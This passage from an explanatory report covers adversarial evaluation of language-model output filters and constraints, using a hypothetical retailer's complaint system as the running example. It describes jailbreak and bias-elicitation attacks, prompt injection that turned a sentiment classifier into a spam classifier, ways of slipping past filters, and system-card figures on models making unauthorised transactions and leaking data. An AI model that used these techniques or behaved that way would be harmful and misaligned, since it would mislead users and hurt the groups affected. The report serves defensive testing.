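In one study of ten models, researchers attacked each model only on the kinds of bias where it had already passed, and used the lowest score from any attack as the result. No model's overall score stayed above 0.5. Gemma 2 27B fell from 0.64 to 0.16, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.51 to 0.40, and Phi-4 from 0.64 to 0.48. Phi-4's result leaves out two of the seven attacks because the model too often failed to understand the prompts. On average, translation into languages with little training data was the most effective attack, and role-playing was the least effective.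 Using the lowest score reflects how an attacker would choose the attack that works best, but it also picks up chance variation, since each kind of bias has only 20 plain prompts.

### Realistic questions with small differences

Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, look for bias in ordinary requests for help. For example, a user who mentions being a male or female co-founder might ask for an email proposing how to divide a new company's shares. Grok-4 proposed 40% for the man and an equal third for the woman.

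A language model wrote such questions, five target models answered them, and a judge compared the answers across groups. The search kept and revised the questions with the highest score:

score = bias × (1 − relevance/5) × (1 − acknowledgment/5) × (1 − refusal/2)

Ratings for bias, relevance and acknowledgment run from 1 to 5. Relevance is high if the group matters to the question, as it may for medical advice, and acknowledgment is high if the answer openly discusses the bias. Refusal is 1 if the answers differ because the model declined to answer for one group, and 0 otherwise. A strongly biased answer, rated 4 for bias and 1 for both relevance and acknowledgment, gets a score of 2.56. If acknowledgment is 4 instead, the score falls to 0.64.

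After checking by hand, the researchers were left with about 400 questions on sex, race and religion, which make up a benchmark called CAB. They then tested nine other models on these questions. On a scale where 1 means no bias, average scores were low, ranging from 1.41 for GPT-5 to 1.95 for Qwen3-235B, both on questions about sex. But more than 65% of the questions about sex drew a biased answer from at least one model.

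That figure sounds worse than it is. If each of the nine models independently gave biased answers to 11% of the questions, at least one would do so on 65% of them (1 − 0.89⁹). Neither figure estimates how common bias is in everyday use, because the search selected questions that provoke bias. But it selected them using five other models, and an attacker who searched on GPT-5 itself might find worse cases. When the questions suggested the group through a first name instead of stating it, the scores fell by about 40%.

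### Forced choices or open questions

Staab and colleagues argue that multiple-choice tests of bias have become too easy for leading models and do not resemble real conversations. A model can pick "Not enough information" every time and still write different emails for men and women. Their share-division example supports this, because no multiple-choice test would have revealed the difference.

Fixed choices have the advantage that code can check each response against a known correct answer. Open answers need a judge, and judges disagree. When Cantini and colleagues compared five candidate judges on 800 prepared answers, chance-corrected agreement with the correct classes ranged from 0.64 to 0.82. According to *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), such judgements are fragile when the text contains spelling and punctuation errors, as customers' complaints often do. Staab and colleagues checked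 their judge against 47 human participants, whose scores correlated well with its own, and against a second judge from another company, which gave similar scores on the questions about sex.

Another flaw in some multiple-choice tests is the lack of a neutral answer. The published examples from CLEAR-Bias offer two groups and no "cannot be determined" option, so a model can give a balanced answer only by ignoring the requested format. If software enforced that format, R and D would both be zero and no model could score above 0.5 for safety, so the scores would reflect the answer options as much as the model.

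The dispute matters less to an operator than to someone ranking models, because the operator knows what form its output takes. The retailer should test its sentiment label, which is a forced choice, with fixed answers that include "unclear". It should test its summary, which is open text, by comparing the summaries produced for different versions of the same complaint.

### How constraints create bias

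A required field about a person can turn a weak association into a recorded fact. Suppose a customer's complaint says nothing about ethnicity, and the model gives "not stated" a probability of 0.90, group A 0.08 and group B 0.02. If the schema allows only the two groups, the mask removes "not stated" and rescales the other probabilities to 0.80 and 0.20. Software that always picks the most probable value then records every such customer as a member of group A.

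The retailer has removed its ethnicity field, but less obvious fields can have the same effect. Suppose it adds a yes-or-no field for whether the customer seems honest. One bit is enough to treat two groups differently, and a courier could exploit the field by claiming in a delivery note that people on a certain street often lie about missing parcels. The retailer should ask about events instead, such as whether the complaint mentions a delivery photo.

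If a field that records who caused the damage accepts only "customer" or "courier", a stereotype about either person can determine the model's answer when the cause is unclear from the complaint. The field also needs an "unclear" value, although Jung and colleagues' two-choice questions were effective attacks even when the available answers included a third option.

Word lists create bias by omission. An operator that wants to prevent ethnic insults might block the names of ethnic groups along with slurs. If the list blocks "Roma", a summary of a Roma customer's complaint to a retailer may say only that the assistant was rude, or may use a wrong word such as "foreign". The retailer's records then show no complaints of discrimination. The list should therefore contain slurs but not the names of groups, and a person should review any summary it affects.

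### Unequal effects of detoxification

Steering against toxicity can have the same effect without a list. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that detoxifying GPT-2 made it worse at modelling text, especially African American English and text that mentions minority groups. They traced this to the training data for toxicity classifiers, where such words and dialects often appear in texts labelled toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They also found that after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the automatic scorer about texts it still rated toxic.

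In a hypothetical example, a model summarizes a text about a customer who could not hear the doorbell because they are deaf. After "The customer is", the model gives "deaf" and "upset" a probability of 50% each. A poorly trained classifier scores "deaf" 0.60 for harmlessness, because the word often appears in insults, and scores "upset" 0.95. Guiding the model with these scores lowers the probability of "deaf" to 39%, and squaring the scores lowers it to 29%. The summary is then more likely to omit that the customer is deaf.

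One reply to this objection is that the classifier and the strength of steering are at fault, so better training data and weaker steering could reduce the damage. Another is that unfiltered toxic text also harms minorities disproportionately, since much of it targets them. In DialoGPT, the mitigation trigger both reduced negative text and narrowed the difference between groups, which offers some support for combining the two aims. But Sheng and colleagues measured the regard expressed in generated text, not how well the model handled a minority dialect, so their result does not directly answer the objection.

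The 2021 evidence comes from older models, and how well a model predicts existing text is only loosely related to how well it summarizes. Newer evidence is indirect but suggests that safety measures can still have unequal effects. Staab and colleagues report that models commonly refuse a question for some racial groups while answering it for others. Neither problem would show up in average toxicity rates, so when the retailer compares steered and unsteered summaries, it should look separately at complaints that mention a minority group and at complaints written in dialect.

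### Which remedies hold under attack

Adding examples of fair answers to the prompt is one of the few remedies that these studies tested under attack. Jung and colleagues found that such examples lowered the attack success rate against most models, but made little difference for GPT-4o and substantially raised the rate for Llama2-13B. Examples of biased answers generally raised the success rate, so an attacker who can add examples to the prompt may undo the benefit.

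Newer models look better on plain prompts, but their record under attack is mixed. In the comparison by Cantini and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B had a safety score of 0.64 on plain prompts, and the older Gemma 7B had 0.44. Under attack, the newer model's score fell by 37% on average, while the older one's rose by 11%. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in both conditions, scoring 0.46 against 0.25 on plain prompts and losing an average of 17% against 33% under attack. These comparisons are rough because the two Gemma models differ greatly in size, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had passed on only one kind of bias, so the researchers could attack it only on that kind.

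Sheng and colleagues showed that their mitigation triggers worked on ordinary prompts and on new names, but these tests are not evidence that the triggers resist attack. Low bias on BBQ's original questions is not evidence of robustness either, as Phi-4's results on the longer texts show.

Removing information or fields gives a firmer guarantee. If the schema has no field for ethnicity or honesty, no complaint can make the model fill one in. The retailer's software can also replace the customer's name with the same placeholder in every complaint before it reaches the model. Then x₁ and x₂ are identical, so gap(x) is zero for every complaint, including those an attacker writes. But dialect, a street address or a mention of a mosque can still suggest a group. The software also has to leave the name in when it matters to the complaint, such as when staff made fun of it.

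To check for remaining bias, the retailer can swap such details in a set of complaints and compare the labels, the summaries and the share of complaints the model declines to record. It should look at the complaints with the largest gaps as well as the average, and rerun those complaints several times, because the largest of many noisy differences is often large by chance.

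## Testing against an attacker

Swapping a customer's name or dialect tests only one of the retailer's rules. A full test covers all of them, includes people who are trying to break them, and checks that the system still handles ordinary complaints. It has six steps:

1. Write down what counts as a pass.
2. Run harmful and harmless requests through the system, each with and without the constraint.
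3. Vary the wording, the language and the source of the text.
4. Let testers study the defence and adapt their attacks to it.
5. Have a second judge check the first.
6. Report the results separately for each type of failure.

### Writing the pass rule

Testers should agree on what counts as a failure before they see any results, because it is tempting to excuse a borderline record afterwards. The retailer might decide that a summary may report a courier's abuse but not repeat a slur, and may mention a customer's ethnicity only if the complaint does.

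Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what can go wrong without such a rule. They examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of attacks. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and ten others concerned political activity. They judged that answering one of those ten would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two would clearly be allowed, and answering the other seven would be borderline. The earlier study had reported attack success above 80% on these ten requests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

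The right rule also depends on who reads the output. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that getting a chatbot to repeat harmful text reveals no meaningful new weakness, since the attacker already has the text. But if a complaint gets the retailer's system to repeat a slur, staff read the slur in a record they trust, so the retailer should count the repetition as a failure.

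### Choosing and varying the requests

Running each request with and without the mask, and changing nothing else, isolates the effect of the constraint. The forced-choice study needed a similar comparison to find that models that refused an open question often gave harmful help once the prompt told them to choose an answer.

Suppose that 12 of 200 harmful requests cause a failure only with the mask on, and 2 only with it off. The other 186 have the same result both times, so they give no evidence about which version is safer. If the mask made no difference, each of the 14 would be equally likely to cause its failure with the mask on or off, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only 1.3% of the time.

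The harmless requests should include some that resemble attacks, such as a complaint that quotes an insult or mentions the customer's religion for good reason. Otherwise the results will overstate how well a crude filter works.

Earlier results on rewording, translation and tool output are good reasons to vary the wording, language and source of each attack. With 50 attack goals, three wordings, two languages and two sources (the customer's message and the courier's note), the retailer has 600 trials. Variants of one request tend to succeed or fail together, so these trials provide less evidence than 600 independent ones would.

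### Six numbers to report together

Any single measure can make a bad system look good. The last column of this table gives the scores for a program that ignores every complaint and always returns a valid record with the outcome "not_recorded".

| Measure | Definition | Always "not_recorded" |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Share of all outputs that pass the validator, counting cut-off records as failures | 100% |
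| Attack success | Share of attack goals that testers reach within k attempts | 0% |
| Severity | Number of successful attacks at each level of harm | None |
| False refusal | Share of harmless complaints that the system declines or blocks | 100% |
| Answer quality | Share of harmless complaints that produce an accurate record | 0% |
| Difference between groups | Average and largest gap between matched complaints, in labels and in refusals | 0 |

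Rando and colleagues call such a system "safe-but-useless" and warn that a defence can trivially produce one by refusing everything.

Attack success needs the number of attempts beside it. If sᵢⱼ is 1 when attempt j at goal i succeeds and 0 otherwise, then for N goals

ASRₖ = (1/N) · Σᵢ max(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₖ)

Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of attacks that ignored k, the number of responses each attack gets per request. A 2023 study reported success rates of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 13B-Chat and 31% for an established one, but the new attack could use the best of 392 responses per request, while the established one had a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

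They also tried repeating the unmodified requests from the set of 160. On Llama 2 7B Chat, at a very high sampling temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once in 50 attempts. The best of 17 specialised attacks in the earlier study had reached 88% with about the same number of attempts. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were hardly harmful, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, any test of a specialised attack should include repetition as a baseline.

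*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter count, in which an attack succeeds only if all k attempts do. If an attack works half the time, five independent attempts will all succeed 3% of the time, while at least one will succeed 97% of the time. The stricter count measures how dependable an attack is. The retailer is trying to prevent even one insult from reaching its staff, so it should count an attack as successful if any attempt works.

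For severity, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). This measures the model's willingness to help rather than the damage, since instructions that would never work can still score 5. The retailer needs a scale based on consequences:

- Level 1: the validator catches a broken record.
- Level 2: the database stores a wrong label, which staff can correct.
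- Level 3: staff read an insult or a guess about someone's ethnicity.

Averaging these levels would let many harmless format errors hide one serious failure, so the retailer should report the count at each level.

### What a test without failures can rule out

If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result is

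p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of the 300 trials fails, the retailer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. One failure would raise that bound to about 1.6%, and five to about 3.5%.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing a failure, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Showing with 95% confidence that this chance is below 5% would take about 5,840 trials without a failure.

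The 600 trials described above would give a bound of 3/600, or 0.5%, only if they were independent. If all the variants of a goal succeeded or failed together, the retailer would have only 50 independent trials and a bound of 5.8%. The actual bound probably lies between 0.5% and 5.8%. Resending an identical message at a temperature of zero adds little information because the model nearly always gives the same answer.

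Attack goals differ in difficulty too. Suppose that 100 goals have an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If every goal has that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each reaches about 63 of them. If attempts at one goal always succeed and attempts at the other 99 never do, the attacker reaches only one. The average is the same in both cases, so testers should record results for each goal.

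Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use such records to predict what happens with more attempts. They model the success rates of different requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. From n attempts per request, they estimate the success rate after N attempts as

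ASR_N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASRₙ) · (n/N)^α

where α comes from the fitted curve and a larger α means that the remaining requests give way faster. With 73% success after 100 attempts and an α of 0.4, the formula predicts 89% after 1,000.

The test covered 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. Predictions of the success rate over 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. Using each request's observed success rate directly gave an error of 12.04 points, largely because this method treats a request that failed all 100 times as one that can never succeed.

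They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. An attack that randomly alters letters did worse than a specially trained one on GPT-4.1-mini on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

The method needs some successful attacks to fit the curve, so it can't help a retailer whose test found none. It also predicts how often a judge will report success, which may differ from how often harm occurs.

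### Testers who adapt

All these calculations assume that one attempt doesn't influence the next. A real attacker learns from each failure, so the chance of success can rise from pᵢ to a higher pᵢ₊₁. The overall probability is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If an attacker's first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each later attempt gains a percentage point, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 90%. With a constant 1% chance per attempt, it would be 18%. The bound from 300 fixed trials doesn't cover this attacker, because it applies only to attacks drawn from the same collection as the test attacks.

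*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against harmful requests and prompt injection, using adaptive attacks. The automated attacks repeatedly proposed inputs, scored the results and used the best ones to produce new inputs. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The table gives four examples.

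| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's instruction after the untrusted text | Above 95 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96 |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to detect attacks | 71 |
| MELON | Runs the task a second time with a dummy instruction and compares the actions | 95 |

Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. The 95% success rate against MELON comes from an attacker who knew its design. The same search reached 76% without that knowledge, so testers who know nothing about a defence may overestimate its strength.

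Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of cases, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely fooled the scoring.

One of their examples closely resembles the retailer's sentiment field. Attackers inserted text that redefined the task into the input of a model that was supposed to label sentiment, and the model classified spam instead, with more than 80% accuracy. The output still looked like an ordinary label, so it would have passed a format check.

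The attackers had large computing budgets and, in the tests on classifiers, could see the detector's confidence score. The retailer's customers see neither the record nor any score, so they would learn more slowly, but the human attackers also succeeded with limited feedback. The 12 defences did not include format masks or systems of typed fields, whose guarantees come from ordinary code. The retailer should still test that code for mistakes, but most of its adaptive testing should target insults, guesses and wrong labels.

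The retailer can give testers the prompts, the schema and a description of every filter, let them see each record, and pay for successes. The testers should try equally hard to break a version with the filters switched off. If they can't, the test is too weak to show whether the filters work. After the retailer fixes a weakness, the testers should look for new attacks, because blocking the old ones doesn't show that the system can withstand others.

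### When the judge is wrong

To decide whether an output is harmful, most researchers use a language model as the judge. Suppose the judge flags a share TPR of the truly harmful outputs and a share FPR of the harmless ones. If the true attack success rate for single attempts is α, the expected reported rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking. In one attack study they cite, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

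False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If 0.5% of the retailer's outputs are harmful, and its judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the measured rate will be 2.4%, and about four in five flagged outputs will be harmless. Missed failures weaken the evidence from a test that finds no harmful outputs. If the judge catches only 70% of them, finding none in 300 trials gives an upper bound on the harmful rate of 1.4% instead of 1%.

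Repeated attempts make it more likely that a false alarm will be counted as a successful attack. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 1,000 independent attempts, even if every response is harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this problem. In one comparison, an attack that samples many responses had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed. Feng and colleagues included this kind of attack in their predictions and relied on automated judges, so false alarms may account for some of the steep rise they found.

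*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four widely used judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from five attacks on four open models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' average accuracy was below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. On some kinds of request the judges were nearly unanimous but wrong, so agreement between them isn't reliable evidence that a judgment is correct.

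The paper concludes that automated judges do little better than chance, but it tested them on a difficult selection of responses. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. The paper also counts 1,437 of the labelled responses as harmful, which is 22%, but gives the percentage as 78%. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that these judges are poor at separating successful attacks from false alarms.

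Labelling only flagged responses also leaves out the harmful ones that the judge missed. Suppose the retailer's judge flags 40 of 1,000 outputs and people confirm that 30 of them are harmful. People then read a random 200 of the other 960 and find 3 harmful ones, which suggests about 14 in all 960. Correcting only for false alarms lowers the judge's reported rate from 4.0% to 3.0%, but including the estimated missed failures raises it to 4.4%.

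The retailer's second judge should therefore be a different model. People should settle the cases where the judges disagree and read a random sample of those where they agree. As with steering, the second judge should not be the system's own filter. Rando and colleagues note that using the filter would give the system a perfect score by definition.

### Why critics expect the cycle to continue

Two position papers from 2025 argue that these problems affect the whole field. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compares the field with a decade of research on image classifiers, in which other researchers bypassed more than 50 published defences, often with attacks that already existed when the defences appeared. Schwinn and colleagues blame this on a focus on benchmark scores over rigorous testing,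 and they see the same pattern emerging with language models.

The new problems are also less clearly defined. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but there is no such test for "harmful" text. Some benchmarks count copying copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A low score can therefore reflect what the developer wanted the model to do as well as an attacker's ability to change that. Commercial models change without notice, so other researchers often can't repeat a result.

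In a paper for an IEEE workshop on deep learning security, Rando and colleagues write that attackers of language models face few limits. Research on images mostly let attackers make only tiny changes to each picture, and even that problem remains largely unsolved. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

The proposed remedies mostly involve making the problem smaller:

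- Test narrow harms separately. Schwinn and colleagues suggest explicit instructions to use slurs, because software can detect slurs far more easily than harm in general.
- Give attacks a goal that code can verify, such as making a model reveal a secret key that it releases only after a hidden input.
- Use open models, published code and shared leaderboards, and ask companies to keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers.
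- State the purpose of each study. Rando and colleagues accept loosely defined attacks when the aim is to expose a real danger, but want formal problems when the aim is scientific understanding.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simple tests can miss real attacks. People found that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to defeat most leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Schwinn and colleagues also concede that models may improve so quickly that results from simplified settings become obsolete.

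They predicted that independent teams would rarely re-test defences for language models, because it costs too much. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12. This partly contradicts the prediction, but their team came from several of the largest AI laboratories and could afford tests that most researchers can't.

These remedies work better for constrained generation than for most of the field, because software can check many constraints exactly. The retailer can keep a fixed set of tests for formats, lengths and listed slurs, and run it after every change. It still needs the adaptive testers to find insults that aren't on any list.

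### The retailer's results

The numbers in this example are invented. The retailer tests its complaint system with the format only requested in the prompt, then with a mask that enforces it. Both versions use the same model, instructions and filters. The matched complaints are in standard English and in dialect, with 20 runs of each. People have checked every reported success.

| Measure (invented results) | Format requested | Format enforced |
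|---|---|---|
| Valid records, all 800 fixed requests | 736 (92%) | 800 (100%) |
| Fixed attacks that succeeded, one attempt each | 12 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Goals reached by adaptive testers within 100 attempts | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Highest severity | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Harmless complaints declined or blocked | 20 of 500 (4%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |
| Harmless complaints with an accurate record | 405 of 500 (81%) | 430 of 500 (86%) |
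| Gap in "negative" labels, average and largest | 4 and 30 points | 4 and 35 points |

With enforcement, no fixed attack succeeded, so the upper bound on the success rate for attacks of that kind is about 1%. The adaptive testers still reached 7 of their 20 goals, because they used attacks that the fixed set didn't contain. With only 20 goals, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from 15% to 59%.

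Breaking the adaptive results down by type of failure shows where the mask helped.

| Attack goal (invented results) | Severity | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the format | 1 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change the sentiment label | 2 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Put an insult in the summary | 3 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Produce a guess about ethnicity | 3 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Five of the six goals that the mask appears to have blocked were format failures, the least serious kind. The sixth was a changed label, and a single case could easily be chance. The most serious failures were equally common in both versions, so safety improved less than the drop from 13 to 7 suggests.

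The 6% false refusal rate also averages over groups with different rates. Suppose 100 of the 500 harmless complaints were in dialect. The enforced version declined or blocked 18 of these (18%) and 12 of the other 400 (3%). The retailer would need to read those 18 complaints to find out whether the model misinterpreted them or the toxicity filter flagged the dialect.

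## Deciding whether to deploy

Whether the retailer should release the system depends on more than its hypothetical test results. Adaptive testers still changed sentiment labels and put insults into summaries, but the harm depends on who attacks the real system and what happens to each record afterwards.

### From failure rates to expected harm

For each type of failure j, let Nⱼ be the number of attempts per month, pⱼ the chance that an attempt succeeds, rⱼ the share of failures that somebody corrects in time, and dⱼ the damage from each of the others. The expected harm is

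H = Σⱼ Nⱼ · pⱼ · (1 − rⱼ) · dⱼ

Tests estimate only pⱼ, and only for attackers like the testers. The harm from errors also depends on how the labels are used. Suppose that 100 complaints a month wrongly receive the label "negative". If staff read every complaint anyway, correcting the labels at a minute each takes less than two hours a month. If a program refunds €40 for every "negative" record, the same errors cost €4,000 a month.

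Automatic refunds would also attract attackers. An attack is profitable when p · g > c, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, g is the gain from a success, and c is the cost of an attempt. With a 1% success rate and a €40 refund, it is profitable if an attempt costs less than 40 cents. Allowing only three complaints per order would limit the chance of success to about 3% per order.

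Attackers' skill matters as well as their number. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic paid people to attack its filters against weapons-related requests. For one version, no participant found a method that got full answers to all eight target questions, but experts outside the programme found such methods with substantial effort and automated tools. Few people would go to that trouble for a €40 refund, and a customer who wants to plant an insult never sees whether it worked. A courier who wants to hide a damaged parcel has a better reason to keep trying.

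An average can hide a small chance of an irreversible outcome, so irreversible outcomes need their own limit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats, although it is about models that act against their developer's intentions. In the retailer's case, staff can correct a label but cannot recall an insulting letter, so a person should approve every letter before it is sent.

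OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in deliberately difficult workplace tasks, telling GPT-5.6 Sol when to ask the user for confirmation lowered its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. The newer GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 6.8% to 4.3%, and it leaked data about as often with the instructions as without them. Both models had to decide when the instructions applied, whereas the retailer's code can require approval every time.

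### What a learned filter can see

A learned filter is a classifier trained on examples to flag or block text. An input filter checks the complaint before the model processes it, so the model doesn't generate answers to blocked complaints, but the filter cannot check what the model would have written. An output filter checks only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that got past both. Attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless material for the model to reassemble, or had the model answer in coded terms that looked harmless without the request.

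The team therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together while the model is writing. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair of filters. That is about half the rate, but a result at least this favourable would occur about a quarter of the time even if the two systems were equally robust.

The retailer needs one filter that reads only the summary, to catch insults, and another that also reads the complaint, to catch guesses about ethnicity.

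### Checking the schema and the record

A filter made for a chatbot checks messages, but many interfaces carry the schema in a separate part of the request. Such a filter could miss a required ethnicity field with no "not stated" value, or an instruction in a field's description. An operator who checks only the schema could miss an insult that the model writes in an ordinary text field.

The finished record can also be meaningless without the schema. If a field's description says that "B" stands for an ethnic group, a filter that reads only the letter cannot detect the reference to that group. Harm may also be spread over several fields, with a street name in one and "people here lie about parcels" in another. The filter should therefore receive the whole record, with its field names and the meaning of any codes. It should check the text after the software has parsed the JSON, because JSON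 allows ordinary letters to be written as numeric codes.

A retailer with one schema can review it at release and after each change, but a firm that serves many shops has to check every schema when it arrives and then check every record.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It catches 950 harmful requests, misses 50, and blocks 4,995 harmless ones. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of blocked requests that are really harmful is

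π · d / [ π · d + (1 − π) · f ]

which here is 950 / 5,945, or 16%. If one request in ten were harmful, the same filter's alarms would be right about 95% of the time.

Small differences in the false-alarm rate f matter a lot when harm is rare. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured false-alarm rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service on one set of harmless prompts. Every row of the table uses an assumed detection rate of 95%.

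| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% |
| 0.5% | 4,995 | 16% |
| 1.0% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 2.2% | 21,978 | 4% |

The 50 missed requests don't all cause harm, since the model may refuse some of them if the format allows a refusal. But an attacker whose request is blocked can reword it and try again.

Adding a filter on the output helps less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests, because requests that get past one filter are often unusual in ways that get them past another. If the output filter also caught 95% and its errors were independent, only two or three of the 50 attacks that the input filter missed would remain. If it catches only 60% of them, 20 remain. Adding it could also nearly double the number of harmless requests blocked. *GuardrailAgent* uses the appropriate test, measuring the output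 filter on attacks that the input filter missed.

### Detection, false alarms and cost

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters from 17 developers. None of the three researchers sells filters. Some of the filters were small specialised classifiers, and others were general language models instructed to judge the text. The table shows a selection.

| Filter | Task | Detected (%) | False alarms (%) | Seconds | Dollars per 1,000 |
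|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Harmful requests | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Harmful requests | 93.5 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Harmful answers | 95.8 | 0.0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | Harmful answers | 95.4 | 0.0 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Ministral 3B | Harmful answers | 96.1 | 6.9 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| PIGuard | Prompt injection | 92.1 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
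| Lakera Guard | Disguised harmful requests | 95.3 | 81.9 | 0.21 | Free tier |

Specialised filters did as well as general models on plain requests and answers, and ran about five times faster. On disguised requests, the filters tended to react to the disguise. Lakera Guard flagged 81.9% of harmless requests worded like attacks, though ordinary messages are rarely worded that way. Newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms but seldom detected more attacks.

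The zeros in the table come from 300 clear-cut harmless prompts. They are compatible with a true rate of about 1%, or 9,990 blocked requests in the example. The answers also left out hate speech, so these figures don't show how well any filter would catch insults in the retailer's summaries. PIGuard detected 92.1% of fixed attacks here, but the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues got past it 71% of the time.

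Waibl and colleagues also nearly ranked the wrong filter first. A small Mistral model scored 97% on harmful requests in an early run, but the team became suspicious because another Mistral model had written part of the test. After they paraphrased that part, the score fell to 94%, while the other filters' scores barely changed. An operator who generates test complaints with one company's model should use a filter from another company, or at least check whether the shared source inflates the filter's score.

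Anthropic's own figures cover only weapons-related requests, but they come from real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using a probe, a simple formula applied to internal values the model already computes. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the exchange is blocked.

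| Anthropic's system | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Production requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

The original filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing than the model alone. Cunningham and colleagues compare their new system's 0.05% refusal rate with that 0.38-point increase, but their own version of the older filters refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for a small part of the drop. Its saving in computing is much larger. Outside operators cannot add the new system to their own models because it needs access to the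 model's internals.

For a retailer with 10,000 complaints a month, even GPT-5.2 as an output filter would cost less than $10. At that scale, the retailer should choose the filter that is most accurate on its own complaints.

### How strict to be

Strict filtering is easiest to defend when a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company chose a wider safety margin against cyberattack requests for now, while it works to reduce false alarms. The drawback is that a wider margin blocks more legitimate requests. In the base-rate example, the filter blocks about five harmless requests for every harmful one it stops, and security researchers or customers who quote abuse will be blocked far more often than other people.

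A rough calculation shows where each side is right. Let L be the damage from letting a harmful request through and B the burden of blocking a harmless one. The filter does more good than harm if

950 · L > 4,995 · B

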